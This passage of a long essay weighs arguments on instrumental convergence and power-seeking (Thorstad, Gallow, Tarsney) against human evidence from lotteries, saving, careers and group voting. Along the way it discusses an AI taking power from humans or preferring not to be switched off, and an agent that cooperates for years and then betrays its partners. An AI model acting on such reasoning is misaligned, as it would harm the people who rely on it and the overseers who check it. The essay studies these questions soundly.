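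The count also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Similarly, we could split the school-leaver's job at the family firm into ten jobs that differ only in desk colour. The firm would then offer ten of the 13 careers, and if the careers' values were independent, joining the firm would be best for 77% of goals.

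Nobody would choose a career this way, because the ten jobs are worth almost the same to her. But someone who gives that answer has to judge which options differ in ways that matter, as well as count them. For people, that judgement is often easy. A large inheritance makes different kinds of life possible, so the claim that money is useful for many human goals still holds despite the objection. That claim doesn't show whether people will pursue as much money as they can.

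### Biases and trade-offs

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also asks what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds they may favour keeping their options open.

These biases can be small. Suppose a man has three job offers. Two are for known jobs, and the third employer will toss a coin to decide which of two other jobs he gets. If the values of all four jobs are independent and uniform, the coin toss is the best offer for 29% of goals (7/24), compared with 35% for each known job. Without any bias, each offer would be best for a third of goals. The coin toss does slightly worse because an average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value.

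Biases can also conflict. A successful coup might give a general many options, but attempting one would leave a lot to chance. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He also argues that an AI that took power from humans might lose options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, a landowner who drove out all his tenants could no longer have them harvest his crops.

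In the same discussion, Gallow said critics could reasonably dispute how he assigned probabilities to desires, but should then say which probabilities they would use instead. Tarsney shows how much the conclusion depends on this choice. He considers expected-utility maximisers with random utility functions, and assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agents are not indifferent between all outcomes. He measures an agent's power by which probabilities it can give to the various outcomes.

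If one position lets an agent do everything a second does and more, an agent picked at random is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the possibilities of the second in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney thinks such results are still informative, but concedes that real choices rarely fit them, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another.

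For example, a small state might belong to an alliance that will adopt one of four policies. The alliance offers it either a veto over one policy or the right to sponsor one. If it vetoes a policy, the other three are equally likely. If it sponsors a policy, that one has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each offer, where a policy is worth 1 if the state likes it and 0 if it doesn't.

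| What the state wants | Veto | Sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one disastrous policy | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one particular policy | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A state should take the veto if it is easy to please and the sponsorship if it is hard to please. Neither offer simply gives more power. Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of them a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict the small state's decision, an observer would need to know something about what it wants.

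The problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could block any policy and ensure the adoption of any other, so it would not have to choose between the two abilities. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of dominating everyone else, unless the attempt would require very large sacrifices or they expect to do very well without it. It may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

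### Predictions for people, firms and states

If Goal Realization is true, an unexpected gain in money, health or knowledge should usually help people get what they want, whatever that is. Cash and good credit should be useful to a firm whether it wants to grow or to remain a family business, and tax revenue should be useful to a state whether it plans to build hospitals or a navy. This doesn't imply that people, firms or states will try to get more of these things. A woman who turns down a promotion to spend time with her children is not a counterexample to Goal Realization, because the extra salary might still have been useful to her.

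Goal Pursuit predicts that people will put in only as much effort as their goal justifies. They will take easy opportunities to become more capable, and do less of this when it gets harder or they have less time left to benefit. A bakery that wants to stay open through bad winters should save until it has enough to do so, whereas one that wants a branch in every town should keep expanding. We need evidence about how people save and spend to tell whether they stop when they have enough.

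States may find it harder to stop seeking power because one state's security can depend on another's weakness. But people can sometimes have power without taking it from each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. People have to compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, as two governments might over a river that supplies both countries.

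The human equivalent of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be a person, firm or state that kept gathering power no matter what this did to everyone else. An agent can want power without behaving this way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Similarly, Grace points out that corporations seek power, yet most people do not regard them as a threat to human survival.

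Such restraint may have different causes, however. A government might leave its neighbours alone because it cares about the people there, or because an invasion would fail. If conquest became easy and safe, we should expect it to hold back only in the first case.

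## Do people choose consistently, and do they accumulate without limit?

People are easier to study than governments. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a government would invade its neighbours once conquest became safe, but researchers can offer thousands of people the same choices, and lotteries make some people much richer by chance. Economists have used such evidence to test whether people's choices fit any utility function, and whether people who could have more money always try to get it.

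### Contradictions in a shopping basket

An economist who runs a revealed-preference test looks for contradictions in what people buy, regardless of what they say they want. Suppose apples cost £2 and bananas £1, and a shopper buys four apples and one banana for £9. One apple and four bananas would have cost her only £6, so she apparently prefers the basket with more apples. The next week apples cost £1 and bananas £2, and she buys one apple and four bananas, again for £9. Four apples and one banana would have cost £6, so she now apparently prefers the basket with more bananas, which contradicts her first choice.

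Each week she could have bought the other basket and £3 worth of extra fruit. If she always prefers more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such contradictions are. Normally, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper likes her basket at least as much as any other she could have afforded. Afriat's method applies this rule only to baskets that cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The efficiency index is the largest e that removes every contradiction. Each week she spent £9 and rejected a basket that cost £6, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67. This means she wasted up to a third of her money. In the second week, for instance, she could have paid £6 for a basket she had already chosen over the one she bought for £9.

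Like the traveller who kept swapping tickets, she may have a reason that her purchases don't reveal, such as a guest in the second week who was allergic to apples. A shopper can't fail the test if prices stay the same and she spends more every year, because each basket costs more than all the earlier ones, so nothing she buys can contradict a previous choice. A ministry whose budget grew every year at constant prices would also pass, even if its priorities were muddled.

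### Twenty-five choices between two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used a test that was much harder to pass by luck. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, who each made 25 choices online. In each round, the participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one by picking a point on a line. On one line, she could have 20 blue tokens and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, so a blue token cost about two-thirds as much as a red one. The computer drew a new line at random each round, which changed both the prices and the budget.

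At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant received 25 cents for each token she had put in that account in that round. The colours meant nothing outside the experiment, so inconsistent choices are harder to explain by an outside reason like the guest's allergy.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. These averaged 0.659, about the same as the fruit shopper, and all contradicted themselves at least once. Among the real participants, 23% never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold another economist had suggested for treating someone as close enough to consistent.

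Most people's choices were therefore far from random but still some way from perfectly consistent. High-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income ones, and the youngest group scored 5.1 points higher than people aged 65 or over. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

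Because the index depends on the worst contradiction, one large slip can lower it more than a dozen small ones. A participant who was careful in 24 rounds and careless in one could score below somebody who was slightly careless throughout.

### Consistent about what?

A high score shows that some utility function fits a person's choices, but very different functions can fit equally well. Suppose a line runs from 100 blue tokens to 50 red ones, so blue tokens are half the price of red ones. The table shows what three participants would choose if each followed a simple rule in every round.

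| Rule | Choice on this line | Payment | Average payment | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same number in each account | 33.3 blue, 33.3 red | €8.33 for certain | €8.33 | 1 |
| Put everything in the cheaper account | 100 blue | €25 or nothing | €12.50 | 1 |
| Put everything in the red account | 50 red | €12.50 or nothing | €6.25 | 1 |

The participant who splits her tokens equally wants to avoid all risk, and the one who always buys the cheaper tokens wants the highest average payment. The participant who always buys red tokens is harder to explain, because on this line blue tokens would give her the same chance of twice as much money. But within the experiment she behaves like a paperclip maximiser, since her choices perfectly fit a utility function that counts only red tokens.

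Choi and colleagues found that only 29 participants almost always chose the same end of the line. They also calculated a stricter score by adding an imaginary copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay out, someone who cared only about money should have treated the colours alike. The average score fell to 0.733. The collector of red tokens scores lower on the stricter test, but the cautious participant and the bold one still get perfect scores.

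A perfect score shows only that someone's choices fit a single ranking of pairs of token amounts. This is a weaker condition than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it doesn't show that she maximises expected utility. Choi and colleagues also point out that people may adopt a simple rule because a decision is complicated, and that the rule can make their choices consistent even if it doesn't match their underlying preferences. Someone who splits her tokens equally might be extremely averse to risk, or might just want to finish quickly.

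### Do consistent people have more money?

To see whether the scores were related to life outside the experiment, Choi and colleagues compared them with household wealth, excluding pensions. They used the score of whoever was most involved in managing the household's finances. Their main comparison covered 517 households and adjusted for factors including income, education, occupation and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, or about €17,000 for a household with €93,000, the median in their data. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%.

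The link hardly changed after adjusting for income in earlier years, attitudes to risk or conscientiousness, which suggests that the scores weren't simply measuring past income or caution. It became somewhat weaker after also adjusting for results on a three-question test of whether people reflect rather than give an intuitive but wrong answer.

Housing may account for some of the difference. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax rules at the time made owning one unusually advantageous. Perhaps consistent people were better at spotting this. The study cannot rule out that wealth makes people more consistent, since managing money could give them practice in making careful decisions. The estimates are also fairly imprecise.

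Even if consistency helps people become richer, they might want the money only to spend it on something else. A couple who consistently prefer an early retirement to a new car will build up savings and then spend them. The experiment could not show whether anyone would stop accumulating, because participants had to choose a position on the line and so could not leave tokens unclaimed.

### How much money do people say they want?

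Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Participants chose between imaginary lotteries with equal chances of winning, so that they would not lower their answers to avoid the long hours or risky investments that getting rich usually takes. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before.

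In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In the United States, however, most participants wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. A country's level of economic development did not predict whether its people had limited or unlimited wants.

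The steps between prizes were large, so someone who wanted $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million. But these gaps don't explain why most people turned down the largest prize, $100 billion, when it would have cost them nothing extra. Their choice is surprising if money is useful for almost any goal, because someone who needed only $10 million for herself could have taken the $100 billion and spent the rest on vaccines.

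She may have thought that enormous wealth would ruin her friendships or endanger her family. Or she may have taken a question about her ideal life to be about her own comfort, and not considered what she could do for anyone else. In the second case, she might still have a use for more money, but her answer does show that she was not trying to own as much as possible.

People might also raise their targets as they get richer. A man who wants a car may buy one and then want a boat, so he always wants something more, even though each want is limited. *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, from the British sustainable prosperity research centre CUSP, recounts that economists made an objection of this sort to the study. They cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin that used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?* that this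 work relied on highly selective subsets of the data. A survey that asks people only once can't settle the matter, because it doesn't follow them as they get richer.

### What lottery winners do

Economists can use lotteries to study how people behave when they become richer. A winner who only wanted to be as rich as possible would invest the prize and work no less than before.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, tested this with about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways, so they compared players whose chances had been the same. In one group, 1,509 people had each won exactly one prize of a certain type in the December 1990 draw, and only luck determined how large it was.

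Winners almost immediately reduced their annual earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, cut earnings by 5.5%, the working week by 1.3 hours, and the share of winners in work by about two percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change occupation or employer. Their income from self-employment fell too, although several earlier studies had found that windfalls encourage people to start businesses.

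Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people before and after they won state lotteries. For each extra dollar of unearned income a year, households worked less and earned about 50 cents less. They also paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so they spent 60 cents more.

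Each $100 of the total prize reduced household earnings by $2.30 a year, so a $500,000 prize would reduce them by about $11,500. The reduction was $1.30 per $100 for households in the lowest quarter by income and $3.10 for those in the highest. If high earners worked mainly because they cared more than others about getting rich, we might expect them to cut back less. But they also had more earnings to give up, and most people in the highest quarter are far from being billionaires.

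Golosov and colleagues found that lottery winners saved most of the money for later years. People who plan to spread a windfall over the rest of their lives should save most of it, so large savings soon after a win wouldn't by themselves show that the winners wanted to accumulate wealth.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018) found in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* that Swedes who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This supports the claim that money helps people achieve what they want, and is compatible with the finding that winners then put less effort into getting more.

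Lottery players may not be typical, and people determined to become rich might avoid lotteries because the odds are poor. This matters less for the Swedish study because many of its winners had savings accounts that paid prizes in place of interest, and around half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s. The size of the prizes is a more serious limitation. A million kronor was only about six times a typical Swede's annual disposable income, so most winners were still far from the $10 million that many people said would be enough.

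### Why do the very rich keep saving?

Many people who already have more than $10 million keep saving. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) found that people with higher incomes save a larger share of what they earn. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) tried to explain this using American household surveys from 1983 to 1995.

Economists usually start from the life-cycle model, in which people save while they are working to spend later, mostly in retirement. Carroll found that a sophisticated version of the model got average wealth about right only because it overestimated the wealth of the typical household and greatly underestimated that of the richest. Even when he assumed that people were much more patient, the model predicted much less wealth for the top 1% than they actually held.

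The model also did not fit the behaviour of old people well. Someone who wants to spend all her money before she dies can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Counting home equity, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in this form, but the richest 1% held only 10%. Carroll admitted that this evidence was not conclusive, because annuities can be poor value and an old person may want cash for a huge medical bill. But people who save only for themselves and have no annuities should eventually run down their wealth. In the model they did so at a substantial rate by 80, but the wealth of the richest 1% levelled off at around 65 and did not noticeably fall after that.

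A wish to leave money to their children may not explain why they kept saving. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. None of the eight wealthy people in a three-hour discussion about saving mentioned it. People may not admit all their motives, so Carroll also looked at wealthy old people without children. Essentially none reported spending more than their income, although there were too few of them to track how their wealth changed with age.

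Carroll concluded that the simplest explanation is that people value wealth itself, or value something that unspent wealth gives them, such as power or status. In his model, a person divides her lifetime resources between spending, c, and wealth that she never spends, w, and gets utility from both. A simple case, with amounts in millions of pounds, is

U = −1/c + ln(w + 4).

An extra pound of spending adds utility in proportion to 1/c², and an extra pound of unspent wealth adds it in proportion to 1/(w + 4). She does best when the two are equal, so w = c² − 4. Someone with £2 million over her lifetime spends all of it. With £8 million she spends £3 million and keeps £5 million, and with £106 million she spends £10 million and keeps £96 million.

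The woman who spends everything and the woman who keeps over 90% of a fortune have the same utility function. So how much people save is not a reliable guide to how greedy they are, since an ordinary household might behave like a rich one if it had the money. The richer woman is not a paperclip maximiser either. If she cared only about her wealth, she would have kept the £10 million too, or as much of it as she could without starving.

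The model is not the only explanation for these fortunes. Wealth can grow because its owner does not get round to spending it. If £10 billion earns 5% a year, its owner has to spend £500 million a year to stop getting richer. The owner may also plan to give the money away. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, but someone who observed him only while he was building it could have thought he wanted to keep it.

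### Wealth, independence and control

Carroll's explanation does not distinguish people who want wealth itself from people who want the power or status it brings, because both would save in the same way. As with the mouse and its lever, an observer could tell them apart if wealth stopped bringing power or status. For example, a billionaire who still worked every weekend to increase a fortune he had to keep secret would seem to want wealth itself.

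People can also want power for different reasons. Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to place more value on both power and independence. Money can help someone control other people or avoid being controlled by them. A nurse might accept £20 less a week to choose her own shifts, but pay nothing to choose her colleagues' shifts. If she did pay to choose theirs, it could still be because she thought she would draw up a better rota or expected favours in return. To show that she valued control for its own sake, an experimenter would have to make sure that she gained nothing else from it.

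How much people try to accumulate depends partly on whether they want independence or control over others. Someone who wants only independence has little reason to accumulate more once she can live on her savings and nobody can tell her what to do. A lottery winner who drops her Friday shift has used money to buy some of that independence. Someone who wants control over others can always find more people to control, and will come into conflict with anyone who wants control over the same people. A company founder who refuses to sell shares, even though he could never spend the proceeds, may be keeping them for the votes.

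## Do the people who care most about money and power get the most of it?

A founder who keeps his shares for their votes wants control, but may not end up with more of it than a rival who wants it less. In the exchange about AI risk, one participant claimed that people who care only about gathering resources tend to gain power steadily. If so, people who want money or power more at 20 should have more of it at 40, and those who want nothing else should have the most.

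### What would confirm the claim?

To test this, researchers would have to measure how much people want money before they have had a chance to earn it, and then follow all of them, including those who go bankrupt. They would also need enough people with extreme motives. Suppose that wealth depends on motive like this:

W = 0.25m − 0.05m²

Here m is how far someone's desire for money is above the average, in standard deviations, and W is their later wealth relative to that of a person with average desire. Wealth rises with desire until m = 2.5 and then falls. If desires follow a bell curve, only about six people in 1,000 are past that point, so a study of 500 people would include about three of them. The researchers could easily find that wealth rises with desire but miss the fall at the highest levels.

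Studying only people who are already rich would be worse. Imagine that 1,000 people care about nothing but money and invest everything they have in new companies. Fifty of them end up with £10 million each, and the rest end up with nothing. Another 1,000 people keep steady jobs and save £600,000 each. Every millionaire belongs to the first group, but that group's average wealth is £500,000. Drawing conclusions from the millionaires alone is an example of survivorship bias, and people who learn about success from tycoons' biographies risk the same error.

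### Ambition and later income

Surveys that follow students into middle age avoid some of these problems. *Zeroing in on the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Nickerson, Schwarz and colleagues, 2003) compared the financial goals of American students in 1976 with their household income and life satisfaction in 1995–1997, when they were in their late thirties. The students had rated the importance of being very well off financially on a four-point scale from "not important" to "essential". The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* lists the sample as 12,894 people, with 45% not responding.

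Later analysis linked financial goals to income from work, both through the occupations people chose and through how much they earned within an occupation. Whether people achieved their financial goals also depended on their personal resources.

This gives the claim some support, but a four-point scale can't identify single-minded people. A student who thought money essential might have thought the same about friendship and God. Students from rich families may also have expected wealth more readily and acquired it more easily. And if people whose careers had gone badly were less willing to fill in the second questionnaire, the survey would make ambition look more profitable than it was.

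Nickerson and colleagues also found that people with stronger financial goals were, on average, slightly less satisfied with their lives, although this effect shrank as household income rose. Their satisfaction with family life was lower whatever their income. Someone who cared only about money would not mind, but most people would, so they have a reason not to put money above everything else.

*From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements*, a Neuroscience News article, describes more recent evidence from two groups of young Icelanders. Adolescents with stronger goals for prestige and education tended to have higher incomes and more prestigious jobs 12 years later, according to Rodica Damian, a psychologist at the University of Houston. These goals are broader than a desire for money, and doing well at school may lead a teenager both to aim higher and to earn more. Ambition seems to go with later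 success, but neither study tests whether people who want only success do even better.

### Do selfish people gain power at work?

Someone who would sacrifice everything for power should at least be willing to bully and deceive. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, tested whether people who do this get ahead. They used personality questionnaires that two samples of American undergraduates and business students, of 457 and 214 people, had completed, and contacted the same people about 14 years later.

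The participants reported their rank, their influence over decisions and, in the first sample, their control over subordinates. In the second sample, 540 colleagues also rated the participants' influence, and their ratings largely matched the participants' own.

In the first sample, people who had been one standard deviation more disagreeable as students had only 0.045 standard deviations more power (plausible range −0.04 to 0.14), which could easily be chance. The figure for extraversion was 0.25. If we treat these figures as simple correlations, the more extraverted of two random participants would have more power about 58% of the time, and the more disagreeable one about 51% of the time. The second sample gave similar results. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones, and disagreeable people had no clear advantage even in organisations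 with a combative culture.

In the second sample, Anderson and colleagues also examined how people behaved at work. The table shows how strongly each kind of behaviour correlated with power and with the two personality traits measured 14 years earlier.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Extraversion | Disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Building alliances and other political behaviour | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
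| Caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was linked to having more power, but they were also less generous, which was linked to having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated these effects at 0.11 and −0.16, so they roughly cancelled out. Extraverts showed more of every behaviour linked to having more power.

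People took the personality tests before they had power, so power can't have caused the results. Surveys such as *Predicting career success* (2018), in which 287 people reported both their personality and their salary, can't rule this out, and power can make people more disagreeable. But the behaviour in the table was measured at the same time as power, so power may have caused it. A manager may intimidate people because she can already fire them, and influential people may find it easier to make allies.

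The samples also leave out some people who matter to this question. Anderson and colleagues excluded stay-at-home parents from the first sample, along with anyone who was self-employed or worked in an organisation with fewer than five employees, such as the founder of a one-man investment business. The participants were about 38 on average and had attended elite universities, and few can have been close to running a large company or a country.

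More importantly, being disagreeable is different from wanting power, and a charming person may care about nothing except promotion. In the table, political behaviour is the most closely linked with power, and that is how we would expect a calm, calculating person who wanted power to behave. The study is therefore good evidence that being disagreeable doesn't help people gain power in ordinary organisations, but weaker evidence that pursuing power single-mindedly doesn't help.

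### Senators and fund managers

Other researchers have looked at people who already hold a lot of power or manage a lot of money. In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2015), the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied all 151 people who served as US senators between 1989 and 1998. Trained coders watched the first minute of 502 videos of speeches, one for each senator in each two-year Congress, as Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* describes. They looked for signs of virtues such as courage and humility, and of vices such as a lack of empathy or pleasure in others' misfortune.

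The study described in *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016) measured senators' influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored their bills. The researchers tried to exclude symbolic bills, which a large share of the Senate signs. Virtuous senators became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Senators who showed vices, particularly signs of psychopathy, gained no influence or lost some. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the more Machiavellian senators may still have had an advantage early in their careers.

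A minute of video is weak evidence of someone's character, especially when the speaker knows the camera is on. Counting co-sponsors also favours senators who persuade over those who threaten or obstruct. And the study included only people who had already won a Senate seat. If candidates can win by being either ruthless or unusually persuasive, ruthless senators will be less persuasive on average than other senators and attract fewer co-sponsors, even if ruthlessness never lost anyone a vote.

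Ten Brinke and Dacher Keltner then studied hedge funds, which ten Brinke had expected to be an arena "where virtue may not be the best strategy". With Aimee Kish, they rated 101 managers from videotaped interviews and compared the ratings with the managers' returns. The average return between 2005 and 2015 was 7.27% a year, according to Fortune (2017). Managers in the top 16% for psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points a year less, according to Firsthand's *Do Psychopaths Make Good Hedge Fund Managers?*. At those rates, £1 million would grow over ten years to about £2.02 million with the average manager and £1.86 million with the more psychopathic ones.

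Those returns belonged to the clients, however. A manager who charges 2% of the fund makes more from £1 billion invested badly than from £500 million invested well, so psychopathic managers might have become richer than the others if they were better at attracting clients. The period studied also included the global financial crisis, and the researchers allowed that such traits might help in other periods or settings.

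Ten Brinke distinguishes winning people over from doing the work, saying that more psychopathic people tend to be able to "talk the talk, but not walk the walk". Financial Advisor cites earlier research in which psychopaths often rose quickly in large organisations, perhaps because they can seem confident and charming. Psychologists still disagree about whether psychopathy helps or hurts leaders. The answer may differ between getting a job and doing it well, and getting the job matters more to someone who wants power.

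One participant in another online discussion suggested that if the determined pursuit of results brought power, top politicians should have unusually consistent beliefs and be competent in many unrelated fields. The participant doubted that they do, but had no data. Another participant, also without data, conceded that politicians were a problem for this view but thought that business leaders fitted it better, and that politicians may have reasons to hide their motives even from themselves.

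### The cost of being willing to do anything

People who would do anything for a goal may have trouble finding partners. A writer in an online discussion of AI made this argument by comparing two kinds of agent. One pursues a single goal without limit, and the other has several drives that switch on when something runs low and switch off when there is enough. The writer argued that the second kind makes a better partner because others can tell when it is likely to betray them, whereas the first might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partners for a gain of 0.01%.

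Suppose Anna and Ben are partners in an accounting firm and each expects to earn £100,000 a year there for ten more years. Anna cares only about money. If the other partners caught her stealing, they would throw her out and she would lose £1 million in future earnings. Ignoring interest and the risk of prison, they can trust her with any amount below that. In her final year they can trust her only with less than £100,000. Ben wants a comfortable life and already has one, so the partners can trust him with £5 million as long as he doesn't fall into debt. They will therefore give him the larger accounts.

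Critics objected, among other things, that Ben must also care about being comfortable in the future. They argued that he is a maximiser, so if he wants to make poverty as unlikely as possible, he could always use another million. The writer replied that Ben might act only when the risk of poverty rises above some acceptable level. This seems to fit the lottery winners who worked a little less and did not use their prize to chase a bigger fortune.

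Another objection was that Anna could imitate Ben. The writer thought this would be hard work, because she would constantly have to decide what a contented person would do. But she could just be a good accountant and drop the act only when a rare opportunity came along. The objection is strong because her partners can judge her only by what she has done so far. Their best protection may be to limit what anyone can steal. Two people who care only about money can still do business if an auditor makes theft unprofitable.

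Ben's predictability could also be a weakness. A rival who knows that he reacts only when his income falls below a certain level can take his clients slowly enough that he doesn't react until it is too late. The writer answered that rivals can also exploit a maximiser's mistaken beliefs. In business, the value of being trustworthy probably depends on how much of the work is cooperating and how much is beating rivals.

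### Groups that resist domination

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm drew on accounts of small-scale societies, including many foraging bands, to argue that their members often unite against a would-be tyrant. They may begin by criticising and ridiculing him, then ignore his orders or move away. In extreme cases they expel or kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group as a whole dominates the individuals who would otherwise be at the top.

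On this account, the band can stay equal even if some members want power, as long as most people dislike being ruled more than they hope to rule. A hunter twice as strong as anyone else can beat any one of the others, but not three of them together. If he openly wants power, the others have reason to combine against him early. The person who wants power most could therefore end up with less of it than someone who wants it less.

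The band has to be able to act together, though, and its members need somewhere else to go. Farmers who depend on stored grain and irrigated land can't leave as easily as foragers. A ruler with soldiers can also stop people from meeting to plan a revolt.

### Where partners cannot leave

If Anna's partners had no way to expel her, report her or leave the firm, she would lose nothing by stealing, whether she took £1,000 or £5 million, and a reputation for dishonesty would do her little harm. Prisoners facing a brutal guard may be in the partners' position, as may workers in a town with only one employer. The people in Anderson and colleagues' study mostly worked in places that their colleagues could leave, which may be one reason bullying brought no advantage.

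Politics can be an intermediate case. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings did not directly apply to elections, although disagreeable politicians might find it harder to keep allies. The University of Notre Dame's *A More Positive Path to Power* mentions Lyndon Johnson as an apparent exception. His biographer Robert Caro attributes his rise to an unquenchable thirst for domination.

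Joseph Stalin is a more extreme case. In the 1920s he allied with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, and then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev. By 1940 his regime had killed all four. Stalin shows that a ruthless person can gain enormous power, but he needed partners on the way up. He did roughly what the critics said Anna could do, since most of the killing came after his partners could no longer remove him.

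It is harder to say how often this works, because historians have written much more about Stalin than about the ambitious officials whose colleagues saw through them and sidelined them.

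## Can a group have goals of its own?

When officials on a committee sideline an ambitious colleague, they act together, but the committee itself may not want anything. One member may be protecting the country and another her own career. A group agent is an organised group that forms and acts on aims and judgements of its own. People who talk about what Toyota or Japan wants usually assume that such agents exist. One reason to doubt this is that a group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

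### A council that goes round in circles

Suppose three town councillors have enough money for one project.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Archive | Bridge | Clinic |
| Beth | Bridge | Clinic | Archive |
| Carl | Clinic | Archive | Bridge |

Amir and Carl prefer the archive to the bridge, Amir and Beth prefer the bridge to the clinic, and Beth and Carl prefer the clinic to the archive. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

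A builder could use the cycle as a money pump. If the council has ordered a clinic, he can offer a bridge instead, then an archive, then a clinic again, for an extra £1,000 each time. A majority will accept each offer, even though no councillor has circular preferences like those of the traveller who kept swapping tickets.

The council can protect itself by voting in a fixed order and never reopening a decision, but then the project that enters the voting last always wins. If the first vote is between the archive and the bridge, the archive wins and then loses to the clinic. The choice therefore depends on who sets the agenda, though an observer who saw the council choose the clinic might conclude that it cared about health.

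Cycles need not be common. Three people can rank three projects without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. In every cycle, each project is somebody's last choice. So if the options were a small, a medium and a large budget, and nobody ranked the medium one last, the council's votes couldn't form a cycle.

### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better than majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five requirements. The procedure must work whatever the members' preferences are, and always rank the options without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single member may always get their way. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no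 procedure meets all five.

The last requirement is the least obvious. Suppose five councillors each give two points to their favourite project and one to their second choice. Three prefer the archive, then the bridge, then the clinic. The other two prefer the bridge, then the clinic, then the archive. The bridge beats the archive by 7 points to 6. If those two councillors then move the clinic below the archive, the archive wins by 8 points to 7. The council now ranks the archive above the bridge, even though no councillor has changed how they rank those two projects against each other.

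Arrow's theorem leaves room for coherent groups. A company whose owner decides everything can have a consistent ranking, although that ranking is simply the owner's. Arrow also considered only how people rank options, not how strongly they prefer them, because he thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense. If the councillors could measure how much each project was worth to each of them on a common scale, they could rank the projects by total worth and would never get a cycle.

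### Three judges and a contract

Groups have to form beliefs as well as preferences, and their beliefs can also be inconsistent. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) discusses a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

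| | P: valid contract | Q: he broke it | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

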